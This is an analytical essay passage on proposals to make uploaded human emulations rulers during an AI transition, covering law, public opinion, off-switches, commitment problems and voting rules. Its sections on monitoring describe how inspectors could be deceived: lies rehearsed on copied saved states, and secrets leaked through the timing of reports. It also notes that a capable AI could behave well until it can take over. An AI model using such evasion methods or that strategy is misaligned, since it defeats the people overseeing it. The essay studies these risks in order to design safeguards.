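Suppose a company in Ohio emulated a retired judge under this bill. The emulation couldn't own her house, marry or manage a business. Anything she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing or running her. The owner would be liable for any harm she did and have to supervise her if her advice could affect public safety. Calling her "aligned" or "ethically trained" wouldn't reduce that liability, so careful selection and testing would have no legal value by themselves.

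A court might decide that a law about AI doesn't apply to a copied human, but the reasons behind such laws suggest that legislators would object. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, studied the debates in Idaho and Utah, interviewed one of the legislators and corresponded with another, and concluded that they treat human genetics as the test of personhood. An emulation has no genes, although the person it came from did. Kalantry points out that this test can't explain why both states count corporations as persons. She prefers a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, in which a natural person must be biologically human and born alive, but other entities can qualify for a more limited status if they can suffer, or if recognising them benefits society. An emulation might well qualify, but it would then have only the rights that didn't infringe on those of natural persons,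 which would fit poorly with ruling over them.

Other legislators object specifically to software in positions of authority. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists AI candidates for public office and AI chief executives among the reasons for a bill that would exclude all software from the legal definition of a person.

Emulations might be able to act through a company instead. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, is considering a new kind of company with no directors or employees. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an AI would manage it, and the company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The legislature returns to the proposal in January 2027. However, each company would need a human or another company as its owner, a committee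 of state officials would decide which ones could operate, and the law would expire after three years unless the state extended it. Such a company might be enough for an emulated researcher who wanted to sell her work, but not for emulations who wanted to govern.

Hoel and Aguirre oppose even this. They argue that machine-only companies would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that takes power from humans, and they want natural persons to control every AI system. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, but this part of their argument has less force against software that reproduces a brain's architecture. They also think personhood requires a single subject who lasts over time, and they see the swarm-like nature of AI as a growing problem. Uploads would raise the same problem if, for example, one judge were copied a hundred times.

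A law written for emulations would need some way to tell a faithful copy from a poor one. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, think an emulated individual might have a claim to human rights, and they call for legal standards with a minimum set of tests. They treat fidelity as a matter of degree because each extra detail in the model takes more resources, but a right is harder to grant by degrees. If the law required a score of 95%, an emulation that scored 94% would be property, and whoever ran the test could remove an emulated ruler by lowering her score.

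### What the public thinks of uploading

A legislature could rewrite all these laws if enough voters wanted it to. The main research on attitudes to uploading comes from a Finnish group. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people. Participants used several seven-point scales to rate the actions of a fictional scientist who lets tiny machines replace his neurons one by one until he wakes up inside a computer. The group's later survey used much the same character.

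The table shows how many points approval changes with each extra point on three other seven-point scales, which measure how interested people are in science fiction, how much they care about moral purity, and how easily sexual matters disgust them. The last column gives the share of the variation in approval that each study's final model explains.

| Participants | Science fiction | Purity | Sexual disgust | Share explained |
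|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | +0.10 | −0.25 | Not in the model | 20% |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.24 | −0.23 | Not in the model | 31% |
| 221 visitors to the same library | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 | 32% |
| 303 Finnish students online | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 9% |

These effects are moderate. In the third study, a person at the top of the science fiction scale would approve about 1.7 points more than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. The studies can't confirm that familiarity makes people more comfortable with uploading, as supporters might hope, because people who already like the idea may read more science fiction. Religious people were more critical in the American sample, but in the first Finnish sample the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other moral views.

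In different versions of the second study's story, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers found no significant difference between these versions, though with about 40 people in each group they could have missed a modest one. Whether his heart kept beating also made no clear difference.

Anyone seeking permission to scan volunteers would benefit if people saw uploading as a way to extend life and not as suicide, but the evidence that they do is shaky. The researchers drew that conclusion partly because people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. But the paper describes a high score on the suicide scale as approval of suicide, and if that is right, the result is the reverse. The link also stopped being significant once the researchers added moral views to the model.

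The later survey of 1,007 English speakers, which found more approval among people who don't believe in an afterlife, suggests that opinion is fairly evenly balanced. Averaging the three groups that Laakasuo and colleagues reported in 2023 gives 4.2 on the seven-point scale, just above the midpoint of 4. But 65% of the participants called themselves atheists or agnostics. If 80% of people believed in an afterlife and the rest were split evenly between disbelief and uncertainty, the same group averages would give 4.0. Feeling that one's life mattered was only weakly associated with lower approval (a correlation of −0.19).

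All these people were judging a man whose upload affected nobody else. None of the studies here asked whether they would accept him as their ruler, and their answers would surely be less favorable. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of US opinion about other digital minds, based on three nationally representative surveys with 3,500 people in total. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans, while 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Some people may make an exception for a copy of a human being, but others may see an upload that wants to govern them as the kind of fast, sentient program they wanted banned.

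Many people would also doubt that the uploads were conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast of 51 experts was that, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist. On that forecast, the other 40% would either think that the uploads governing them were not conscious or be unsure.

### States that would not accept foreign rulers

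Governments would object even if their citizens didn't. If the United States emulated a hundred Americans and gave them authority over the world, China would see a foreign power claiming to rule it, however kind the hundred were. An international team might be more acceptable, but the host country would still have built the machines and could have tampered with the scans.

The closest precedent is the attempt to put nuclear energy under international control. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own dangerous nuclear facilities and inspect every country. No state could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. They had good reason to distrust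 an arrangement that left their rival armed in the meantime. A first batch of uploads that asked other countries to disarm while it kept its own advantage would meet the same objection.

Those countries could also attack. A hundred emulations would need about two million chips, by the 2026 memo's central estimate. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw 2.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide computing facilities on that scale from satellites, and a few missiles could destroy them. The group would need protection from an existing army before it had any power of its own, and that army's government would expect something in return.

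### Who can switch them off

Legal personhood wouldn't free the emulations from whoever controls their hardware. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) examine how American law would treat an AI with the full rights of a natural person. They argue that a mandatory off-switch would still be lawful in almost every situation that matters for safety, as long as the system's state was stored so that it could resume and a trusted reviewer checked the case regularly. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They compare this to the way courts routinely balance the rights of humans.

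For an ordinary emulated citizen, this seems a fair compromise, but a pause could be enough to end a ruler's rule. If a court suspended her for six months, she would feel no time pass, but others would have governed without her. She also couldn't speak at her own hearing unless the court agreed to run her for it. Yet without the power to suspend her, nobody could restrain her. Any person or institution that held this power would share in the power of the rulers it could stop.

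Dividing the switch among several countries would be safer than giving it to one, but physics limits how far it can be divided. At five times human speed, an emulation's chips have to finish each step within 20 microseconds, and in that time light travels only about four kilometres through optical fibre. Each emulation would therefore have to run in one place, under one government. Ten countries could still each host ten of a hundred emulations, so that no single country could stop more than a tenth of them.

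Each host could still pause its ten just before a close vote, or slow them down so that they had less time to prepare. It could also copy their saved states, test arguments on the copies until one worked, and then use that argument on the originals, who wouldn't know it had been tested. Inspectors from the other nine countries might prevent this if they could watch the machines all the time.

Whoever pays for the emulations' hardware has a simpler kind of control over them. Hardware for a hundred costs about $35 billion a year at the memo's central estimate, and a parliament that disliked the emulations' decisions could leave the money out of its next budget.

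### Openness or secrecy

Dai would find uploading carefully selected people somewhat acceptable only if somebody had a way around the social and political problems. The obvious way is to announce the plan and ask for consent, but this takes time. Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea convention from 1973 to 1982, and it didn't come into force until 1994. An agreement about who should govern the world would probably be harder to reach. Even a four-year technical lead, like the one Salamon describes for the nuclear bomb, would run out long before the talks ended.

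Rivals would use the delay to start their own projects. Governments would also bargain over who was in the first batch, each demanding places for loyal people, so the hundred people chosen might be diplomats following instructions rather than kind philosophers. A halt to AI development would provide more time, but Wyeth doubts that a very long halt is possible, because it becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper.

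A laboratory could avoid these obstacles by acting first and explaining later, but it would have no legitimacy, because nobody outside it would have had a chance to refuse. It would also attract the wrong people. Suppose the laboratory secretly invites 10,000 suitable candidates, 1% of them dangerous, to help take control of the world. If 90% of the dangerous candidates accept and only 10% of the decent ones do, 90 of the 1,080 who accept are dangerous, or about 8%. The screening test from the earlier example, which catches 90% of dangerous candidates, would only bring the share back down to about 1%, where it was before the invitations went out.

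Those percentages are guesses, and some decent people would join because they believed humanity had no other chance. But even they would have to be willing to decide for everyone else without asking, which is a worrying trait in someone about to acquire enormous power. The staff would go through a similar selection, because anyone troubled by the plan would leave or never join.

The secret probably wouldn't last either. According to the memo, the scanning alone would need at least 1,500 workers at its peak. If each worker had a 0.1% chance of leaking the plan in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 78%. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the public knew almost nothing about it until 1945, but Soviet spies were inside it for years. Rivals could easily learn of a secret emulation project in the same way, while the people whose consent it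 needed remained unaware of it.

The leaders of an uploading project might plan to hold a vote after uploading the first batch of people. In 1804, French voters approved Napoleon as emperor by more than 99.9%, according to the official count. He already controlled the army and the police, so the result is weak evidence of what people wanted. A vote on the first batch would be meaningful only if its members would lose their power after a no vote.

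Partial secrecy is more defensible. A project could publish who was in charge, how it would choose the people to upload and what they would be allowed to do, while keeping its technical methods and the location of its machines secret. Elected legislatures already oversee intelligence agencies in roughly this way, with mixed success. Publishing the rules would give people something to consent to without helping rivals copy the technology, though rivals would still learn that there was a race.

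Such rules are easiest to agree on before anyone is close to a human emulation, while no government knows whether it would be giving up a lead. States have occasionally reached agreements this early. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that barred any country from claiming the Moon, two years before anyone landed there. But the Moon was worth little to either of them, and the treaty didn't require them to obey whoever arrived first.

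## Whether the first emulations would share power or give it back

Rules that everyone accepts beforehand will help only if the first people uploaded keep obeying them when nobody can force them to. Dai asked Wyeth why those people would upload anyone else once they had power. He had assumed that Wyeth wanted to upload everyone at about the same time, because otherwise Wyeth couldn't be sure of getting a place.

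Wyeth answered that he couldn't be sure of a place in the first batch, though he would fight for one. If he got in, he would probably upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch, and he wouldn't make himself a singleton. He may well be sincere, but Dai was asking about whoever happens to be in the first batch, and even Wyeth's plan gives a farmer in Bangladesh little reason to expect a place in the third batch.

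### Why a sincere promise might not hold

Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. For the proposal, it works like this:

1. Before the first batch has control, it needs other people's chips, electricity and soldiers. It promises to share power later, and people help it because of the promise.
2. With their help it gains control, and it stops needing them.
3. Keeping the promise would now cost the batch some of its power. Breaking it would cost nothing, because nobody could punish the batch.
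4. Everyone can foresee this at the start, so the promise is worth little to them even if the batch means it. They may refuse to help, or attack while they still can.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes the same problem in ordinary autocracies. An elite may promise reforms that would benefit society as a whole, but people often don't believe the promise because the elite would gain by breaking it.

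Two of that year's winners, Acemoglu and Robinson, had modelled the problem much earlier in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can revolt in some years but not in others. The elite can buy off a revolt by taxing itself and handing out the money, but it stops paying as soon as the danger passes. If dangerous years are common, the poor can expect frequent payments and will accept them. If such years are rare, the poor do better to revolt while they can. The elite can then prevent a revolt only by giving them the vote, which lets them set taxes even in years when they cannot revolt.

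Suppose the first emulations promise the rest of humanity half of all income, but pay only in years when people could hurt them. If that is one year in ten, the promise is worth 5% of income on average. The dangerous years would probably all come at the beginning, and after that the promise would be worth nothing. People should therefore insist on real power early, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. However, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't take the vote back once it has granted it, whereas a singleton with a loyal police force could.

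The rulers in this model care only about their own income, whereas supporters would choose the first batch because its members care about more than that. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that fear of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to the poor, but they accept that changes in elites' values probably contributed, especially to votes for women. So people in power do sometimes share it with a group that is unlikely to overthrow them. But women got the vote after decades of campaigning, in countries where they could organise and publish and where politicians had rivals. A singleton's members would face that kind of pressure only if they allowed it.

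### What makes it safe to step down

A ruler who wants to give up power as she promised may still be afraid to. In a model by Debs (2010), an ousted leader's successors may kill him because he can't commit to never using violence again, and they are more likely to do so if his capacity for violence is greater. An emulation would be in particular danger because she could hide a saved copy of herself and run a thousand copies of it ten years later. Even if she had hidden nothing, she couldn't prove it, so her successors might delete every copy they knew of and keep looking for others.

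Augusto Pinochet, whose regime killed about 3,000 people, gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 after losing a referendum held under his own constitution. He had good reason to expect to be safe. An amnesty covered most of the killings, he stayed in command of the army for another eight years, and his constitution remained in force. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) used data from 1875 to 2004 and found that outgoing dictators who could leave their own constitution in place were less likely to be severely punished. But Chile got its election partly by leaving Pinochet able to threaten the new government. A similar deal with the first emulations might leave them in charge of the police.

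Pinochet's protection also did not extend beyond Chile, and in 1998 British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. According to *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018), leaders who presided over mass atrocities can no longer count on a safe exile because international justice has grown, which gives them more reason to cling to power.

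In 1928, an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, a former president of Mexico who had just won a second term after his supporters changed the constitution to allow it. From the 1930s until 2000, every Mexican president came from one party and left office after a single six-year term. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) explains that each president chose his own successor, which ended the violent struggles over who came next. The outgoing president could expect decent treatment from a man who owed him the job, and ambitious colleagues could wait their turn. But the party kept power to itself for seventy years. The first batch of emulations could also rotate offices peacefully among themselves without ever sharing power with anyone else.

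Elections might make giving up power safer as well as fairer. Tanaka argues in *Retirement Planning for Dictators* that autocrats who hold competitive elections fare better after leaving office.

An emulation would also need hardware to run on. At the 2026 memo's central estimate, renting her chips would cost about $350 million a year, however slowly she thought, so a retired ruler would cost as much as a working one. Seven retired rulers could share one set of chips for about $50 million each a year, with each running one day a week and spending the other six in storage. But they would depend on their successors to restart them every week.

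### Several rulers instead of one

Wyeth's other reassurance was that a large enough group of emulations could band together against its worst members, as people do now. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out when this is possible. In their model, a dictator needs a certain share of all power to stay in office. If he controls that much himself, he can rule alone. Otherwise he needs allies, and he keeps his bargain with them only because they could rebel and replace him. No court can enforce the bargain, since a court strong enough to do so would limit the power that he and his allies want to monopolise.

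Suppose ten people are emulated, each person's lineage of copies controls a tenth of the chips, and it takes half to rule. No lineage can rule alone at first, but if one lineage's holdings grow 10% a year faster than everyone else's, it will have half the chips after about 23 years. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* describes dictators who similarly use their position to gain power at their allies' expense, while the allies try to deter them by threatening a coup.

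The other nine would expect this, but each year's gain would be small, and rebelling would be dangerous unless most of them did it together. A lineage that rebelled and failed could lose every copy and saved state it had, whereas an ordinary plotter risks one life. Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings with fixed rules help by making it harder for the ruler to hide what he is taking. Emulations could detect this better than a politburo could, since they could inspect each other's machines. But the meetings restrain the ruler only while a rebellion could succeed. In Boix and Svolik's model, rulers abandon such institutions when the balance of power shifts far enough in their favour, and the two find support for this in data on legislatures and in the history of the Soviet Politburo.

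Even if the ten lineages restrain one another perfectly, they may do nothing for anyone else. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, propose that regimes founded by rebels last so long because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. A first batch that took control together might be just as stable and just as closed to outsiders. Wyeth's comparison with present-day society holds only if people outside the group can also help restrain it.

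### Inspectors who forget

Shulman designed his joint monitoring teams for two states that don't trust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. Every team would include copies from both sides. They would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all could check the camera feeds. Each could raise an alarm without the others' permission. Apart from alarms, they could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them. They would regularly return to their saved states and forget what they had seen.

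Both sides have to trust the inspectors for this to work. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the term "treaty bots" for artificial minds built to enforce agreements. It describes two ways to make one that both sides trust, and how each can fail. The two sides can build the bot together, but one may be too unskilled to spot a flaw the other has planted. Or the less skilled side can build it and the more skilled side can check it, but the builder may be unable to make one that is good enough. If the two sides are the first batch of emulations and the rest of humanity, the emulations will soon be far more skilled.

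Forgetting also has drawbacks. An inspector who is restarted from the same saved state every morning can't notice that a building has been growing for a year, except from records that somebody may have altered. If those being inspected stole the saved state, they could practice a lie on copies of the inspector and then repeat it every day.

Even short messages can leak secrets. An inspector who reports only "violation" or "no violation" once a day, but chooses the second at which to report, can convey about 17 bits of information a day. Over a year, that is nearly 800 characters of text, more than enough to give the location of a missile base. Fixed reporting times would mostly solve this. Ensuring that somebody can act on a reported violation is harder. Two equally strong states can punish each other for violations, but if one side is already a singleton, nobody can stop its violations even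 if an honest inspector reports them.

### Budgets, expiry dates and powers granted in stages

Meng and colleagues say that rulers share power only when they give others a way to penalize them for breaking promises. After 1688, the English Parliament could penalize the Crown because it granted money for one year at a time, with no automatic renewal at the previous year's level. A king who ignored Parliament would run out of money without anyone having to rebel.

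People outside the first batch could grant it computing power in the same way. A yearly grant has an advantage over an off-switch because it ends unless the rulers persuade people to renew it, whereas somebody has to take the frightening step of using a switch. But this assumes that the emulations have no other source of chips. English kings couldn't invent a new kind of money, but emulations who designed their own chips and ran their own factories would no longer need the grant. Whoever grants the chips might also use them to take control, since, as Meng and colleagues point out, anyone strong enough to hold a ruler to a bargain may be strong enough to overthrow him.

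An expiry date on the first batch's authority would be simpler, but somebody would have to enforce it. In 2019, Sudan's military promised to hold elections within 39 months, but it was still in power in 2022. Meng and colleagues argue that a promise to obey institutions is least believable where institutions are weak, which is where people most need it. The first batch would face this problem because its institutions would all be new.

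Governments could instead hand over authority in stages, perhaps letting the emulations advise on AI policy, then inspect data centres, and only later command a police force. This assumes that people who behave well with a little power will also behave well with a lot, but the student leaders in the Swiss experiment often did not. A patient ruler could also behave well until the last stage, when nobody could take the power back.

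Stages would be more useful if each one also brought in more people. Before the first batch received any police powers, outsiders could choose a second batch and other countries could host it. Then nobody would have to rely on the first batch's willingness to share. But a second hundred people would double the cost of scanning, and the delay might be fatal if a dangerous AI were close. The two batches might also join forces against everyone else, though this would be less likely if rival governments had chosen them.

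### People who could not revolt

In the 2025 exchange, a commenter worried that people who want power over others could do anything to emulations on their own private servers without anyone finding out. The commenter doubted that government inspections would protect the emulations for long. The commenter thought that modern democracies stay decent largely because their people could overthrow the government, which emulations on private servers could never do. Over time, the government would come to serve those who could influence it. The commenter added that the same would happen to ordinary people if governments had armies of autonomous drones.

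Wyeth found these guesses plausible but didn't think anyone could predict what a world of emulations would be like. He wanted to be one of the first emulations and help shape that world's culture, laws and technology. When the commenter said it would be better to have a plan now, Wyeth agreed that a plan was necessary but expected people to put an enormous amount of work into one as uploading became practical. Elsewhere, he accepted that governing such a society would be a serious challenge. He thought inspection might be easier than it is today, but that the possible suffering would be much greater, and he noted that factory farms exist despite laws against animal cruelty.

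The commenter's argument is a little too strong. Many societies protect small children, who can't revolt either, because powerful people care about them. Factory farming shows what can happen when powerful people care only a little about a group and cruelty to it is profitable. Wyeth's reply also assumes that he, or somebody like him, will help make the rules, which Dai had questioned.

Early on, someone who wanted to torture an emulation in private would need 20,000 chips and would be easy to find. If an emulation ever fitted on 20 chips, they could hide it at home. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that society will have to monitor privately owned computers, with something like the agencies that protect children from abuse. A digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and delete its memory of everything else. This would protect the emulations, but whoever controlled the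 inspectors could look into every computer on Earth, and nobody has explained how to ensure that they would keep the rest private.

Biological people might also end up unable to revolt, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that treating them well could take few resources. If digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, someone who cared only about total well-being would lose almost nothing, even if digital minds made far better use of resources. Ordinary humans might still get over 90% of what they could want, because advanced technology would make even a 0.01% share enormous.

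They think it is harder to stop one side from trampling the other later. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, but people would then have to trust whoever designed that majority. Without such protection, humans would be very comfortable, but only for as long as their rulers wanted them to be. Their position would be like that of Saudi citizens, who, according to Meng and colleagues, get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics.

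### Votes for people who can copy themselves

In a town of 1,000 voters, a woman who makes 2,000 copies of herself would control two-thirds of the votes if every mind had one. Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* proposes one vote for each original biological person instead, so the woman and her copies would share a single vote. If uploading destroys her body, her vote passes to her emulation, which shares it with any copies. If her body survives the scan, she shares the vote with her emulations.

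Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar rule by asking what people would accept if humans could duplicate themselves at will. They expect that voters would change the constitution to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones, perhaps by making a creator share her vote with her copies. In their later paper, they argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

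Bostrom and Shulman differ from Dearnaley on what else the copies would have to share. Dearnaley would give all the copies of one person a single set of human rights and a single unit of moral worth. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence, though the law may still limit the political power of copies made illegally. Their view is more convincing here because each copy would suffer as much as any other if tortured, so the right not to be tortured can't be divided among 2,001 copies the way a vote can.

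Sharing a vote would also become less fair over time. A copy that has spent fifty years as a nurse may disagree with her original about everything, yet she would have a tiny fraction of a vote, and the other copies could always outvote her within the lineage. The rule doesn't work for an emulation like the fictional Emma, whose makers combined the brains of thousands of volunteers. Regulating copying would avoid some of these problems, but people would break the law, and their illegal copies would still need rights.

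A first batch of emulations that honestly adopted Dearnaley's rule would lose power at the next election, because its hundred members would have a hundred votes among about eight billion, no matter how many copies of themselves they ran.

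## How the proposal compares with the alternatives

A plan that would be reckless in a safe world might be sensible if an AI were about to kill everyone. Anyone judging the proposal therefore has to guess what would happen without it. They also have to decide how much worse a cruel tyranny would be than extinction, and people who agree about all the probabilities can still disagree about that.

### A simple model

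Suppose a good future scores 1, extinction 0, and a cruel, lasting tyranny −L. Someone who sets L at 5 would be indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble between a good future and tyranny at odds of five to one in favor of the good future. Someone who sets L at 20 would need odds of 20 to one to be indifferent.

Suppose the proposal has a 70% chance of producing good rule, a 3% chance of ending in tyranny and a 27% chance of ending in extinction. Its expected score is then 0.70 − 0.03L. The table compares this with three guesses about how a race to build advanced AI might go. All the probabilities are invented.

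| Option | Chance of a good future | Share of failures that end in tyranny | Score if L is 5 | Score if L is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 70% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| AI race that will probably go badly | 20% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| AI race with even odds | 50% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| AI race that a dictator might win | 50% | 10% | 0.25 | −0.50 |

If the AI race has even odds, the proposal is better when L is below 8 and worse when it is above 8. People who fear extinction most tend to set L low. They may think that life under a tyrant is still worth something, or that the tyranny might end one day, so they would accept a 3% risk of it for a better chance of survival. People who fear vast suffering most set L high, because a tyrant with advanced technology could torture more minds than have ever lived. If L is above about 23, the proposal scores below zero, which makes it worse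 than certain extinction.

But a high L doesn't always count against the proposal. In the last row, even someone with an L of 20 would choose the first batch, because the alternative is more likely to end in tyranny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a danger separate from a takeover by the AI itself.

People with a low L should also put more effort into choosing good people, while those with a high L should put more into limiting what bad ones could do. If better selection raised the chance of good rule to 80%, the score would be 0.70 for an L of 5 and 0.40 for an L of 20. If safeguards instead cut the share of failures that end in tyranny from 10% to 2%, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.58.

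### Whether a human tyrant would be worse than an AI

The model treats an AI takeover as extinction. Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He expects an AI that seized power to waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards, because its developers would have trained it partly to be kind.

Suppose a world ruled by such an AI is worth 0.3 instead of 0. For someone with an L of 5, the AI race with even odds then scores 0.62. If a rival AI takes over whenever the proposal fails without producing a tyranny, the proposal's score rises to 0.63, which leaves it only slightly ahead. For someone with an L of 20, the race is now far ahead, at 0.55 to 0.18.

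Davidson gives reasons to doubt the 0.3. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software, which reward them for finishing the job and not for kindness. He is also much less certain about the values of future AIs than about human values. Even if the average AI were better than the average person, the worst AIs could be far worse than the worst people, and those that seized power would probably be among the worse ones.

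Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Davidson on LessWrong that the argument is correct if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. If alignment is hard, an AI that takes over will probably have bad values as well as being willing to disobey. This is a serious problem for Davidson's argument because takeovers are more likely when alignment is hard. Another commenter argued that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, because a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would behave well until it could take over. A candidate for the first batch could do the same.

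Commenters also disagreed about whether a human ruler would at least keep people alive. One argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of their desires concern other people, so even a cruel ruler would want some around. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that a ruler who could build AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans might not keep any humans around. The first commenter still thought extinction would be far worse than a tyranny that left some people alive, because only the tyranny could be reversed.

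That is a good reason to prefer an ordinary tyrant to extinction, but a weaker one if the tyrant is an emulation. Another participant in the discussion found it reassuring that a human ruler has to sleep, will eventually die and has only one body. An emulated ruler might have none of these weaknesses. If she also had a police force of loyal copies, her tyranny could be as permanent as an AI's. She could also still be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely of an AI.

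### Uploading nearly everyone at once

Uploading everybody at about the same time, which Dai first took to be Wyeth's plan, would avoid having to choose a few people and trust them to upload everyone else. It would also help decent emulations restrain cruel ones, at least if everyone started with equal hardware and nobody could make extra copies.

Uploading everyone will not be feasible for a long time. At the 2026 memo's central estimate, eight billion emulations would need 160 trillion chips, four million times the world's supply. If the number of emulations the world could run doubled every two years, it would take about 44 years to grow from 2,000 to eight billion. Scanning everyone at $4 billion each would cost about as much as the world produces in 300,000 years at its present output.

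Even if uploading everyone were cheap, many people would refuse a scan that destroyed their brains, and forcing them would be monstrous. Any mistake would also affect the whole species. If emulations turned out not to be conscious, or if a software fault slowly made them cruel, no biological people would be left to notice. Uploading a small group first is safer in this respect, provided that the group doesn't control everyone who might object.

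### An open market

Hanson would let anyone upload, copy themselves and compete for work. There would be no rulers in the proposal's sense, so no committee would choose them, but lenders would have a lot of influence over who got copied.

He argues that this could make almost everyone better off even as wages collapsed. Suppose a woman who is not an emulation earns $50,000 from her job and $10,000 from investments. If emulations take her job, she breaks even once her investments pay six times as much, which could happen if she owns shares in companies that lend money to emulations. A man with the same salary and no investments loses his entire $50,000, and billions of people are closer to his position than to hers.

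Hanson would tax emulations and pay the people who would otherwise lose. He admits that politicians have often failed to arrange such deals. He also points out that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

Delaying the market could make it less equal, because hardware would be cheaper by then and the first people uploaded could fill more of the jobs with copies of themselves before anyone else was uploaded. Hanson therefore sees a case for speeding up the technology, whereas supporters of the proposal need time to choose people carefully.

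An open market spreads power more widely than a singleton would, which lowers the risk of a single tyrant. But nobody in it could stop a reckless company from building dangerous AI, or easily stop competition from changing what emulations value. Hanson expects emulations to value even hard or short lives, but that may not comfort people who worry most about suffering, since employers and lenders would have helped to select for that attitude.

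### Emulations as researchers and advisers

The most modest alternative is to create emulations without giving them any authority. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, for instance, treats emulation as a possible source of extra labour for safety work. Governments could dismiss an emulated adviser who went wrong, and citizens wouldn't have to accept an emulation as their ruler.

Human decision-makers could then become the bottleneck. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the developments of the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that timeline, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. For an adviser running at five times human speed, the crisis would last six and a half days and the 20 minutes would feel like 100. She could give him much better advice, but he would still have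 only 20 minutes to understand it. He might start approving whatever she recommended, and she would then be making the decisions in practice.

Emulations may still be better as advisers than as rulers. Suppose that using them only as advisers lowers the chance of a good future from 70% to 60%, because they can't act against dangerous AI themselves, but that only 2% of failures end in tyranny. This option then scores 0.56 if L is 5 and 0.44 if L is 20, higher than the proposal in both cases. If the chance of a good future fell to 50%, someone with an L of 5 would prefer the proposal again. The case for giving emulations power therefore depends on how much they could do that elected governments with the same advice could not.

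### A long pause and a careful adviser

Dai's own plan is to pause AI until people have solved metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and how anyone can tell when it is going well. They would then build an AI that is extremely good at philosophy to help finish the work on alignment. He expects the pause to last at least several decades, and would probably want to enhance human intelligence before building this AI. Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also says that enhancing people's biological intelligence first may be the most attractive path.

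Enhanced people would have some of the advantages of emulations, but they would still age, and nobody could copy them. They might also become better at building dangerous AI, so the pause would have to hold while they worked.

Wyeth would like a pause too, but he isn't sure that metaphilosophy is within reach, and he doesn't know how to build a safe assistant of this kind unless it is in effect an upload. He also doubts that a very long pause can last. A pause with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 3%, the chance of lasting that long falls to 22%.

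Another drawback of waiting is that advanced technology might have saved some of the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die every year, so roughly three billion would die during a 50-year pause. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, notes that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to prefer speed.

The proposal probably needs a pause as well, which weakens these objections as arguments for it. If the 2026 memo is right that human-level AI will arrive before the first emulation, governments would have to halt AI for many years to give the first batch a chance. They could use that time for Dai's plan instead. The proposal has an advantage only if a pause would last long enough to produce emulations but not long enough to make a safe AI, or if emulations could keep the pause going after governments no longer could.

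### An AI guided by what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests asking an AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew, so giving him box A wouldn't help him.

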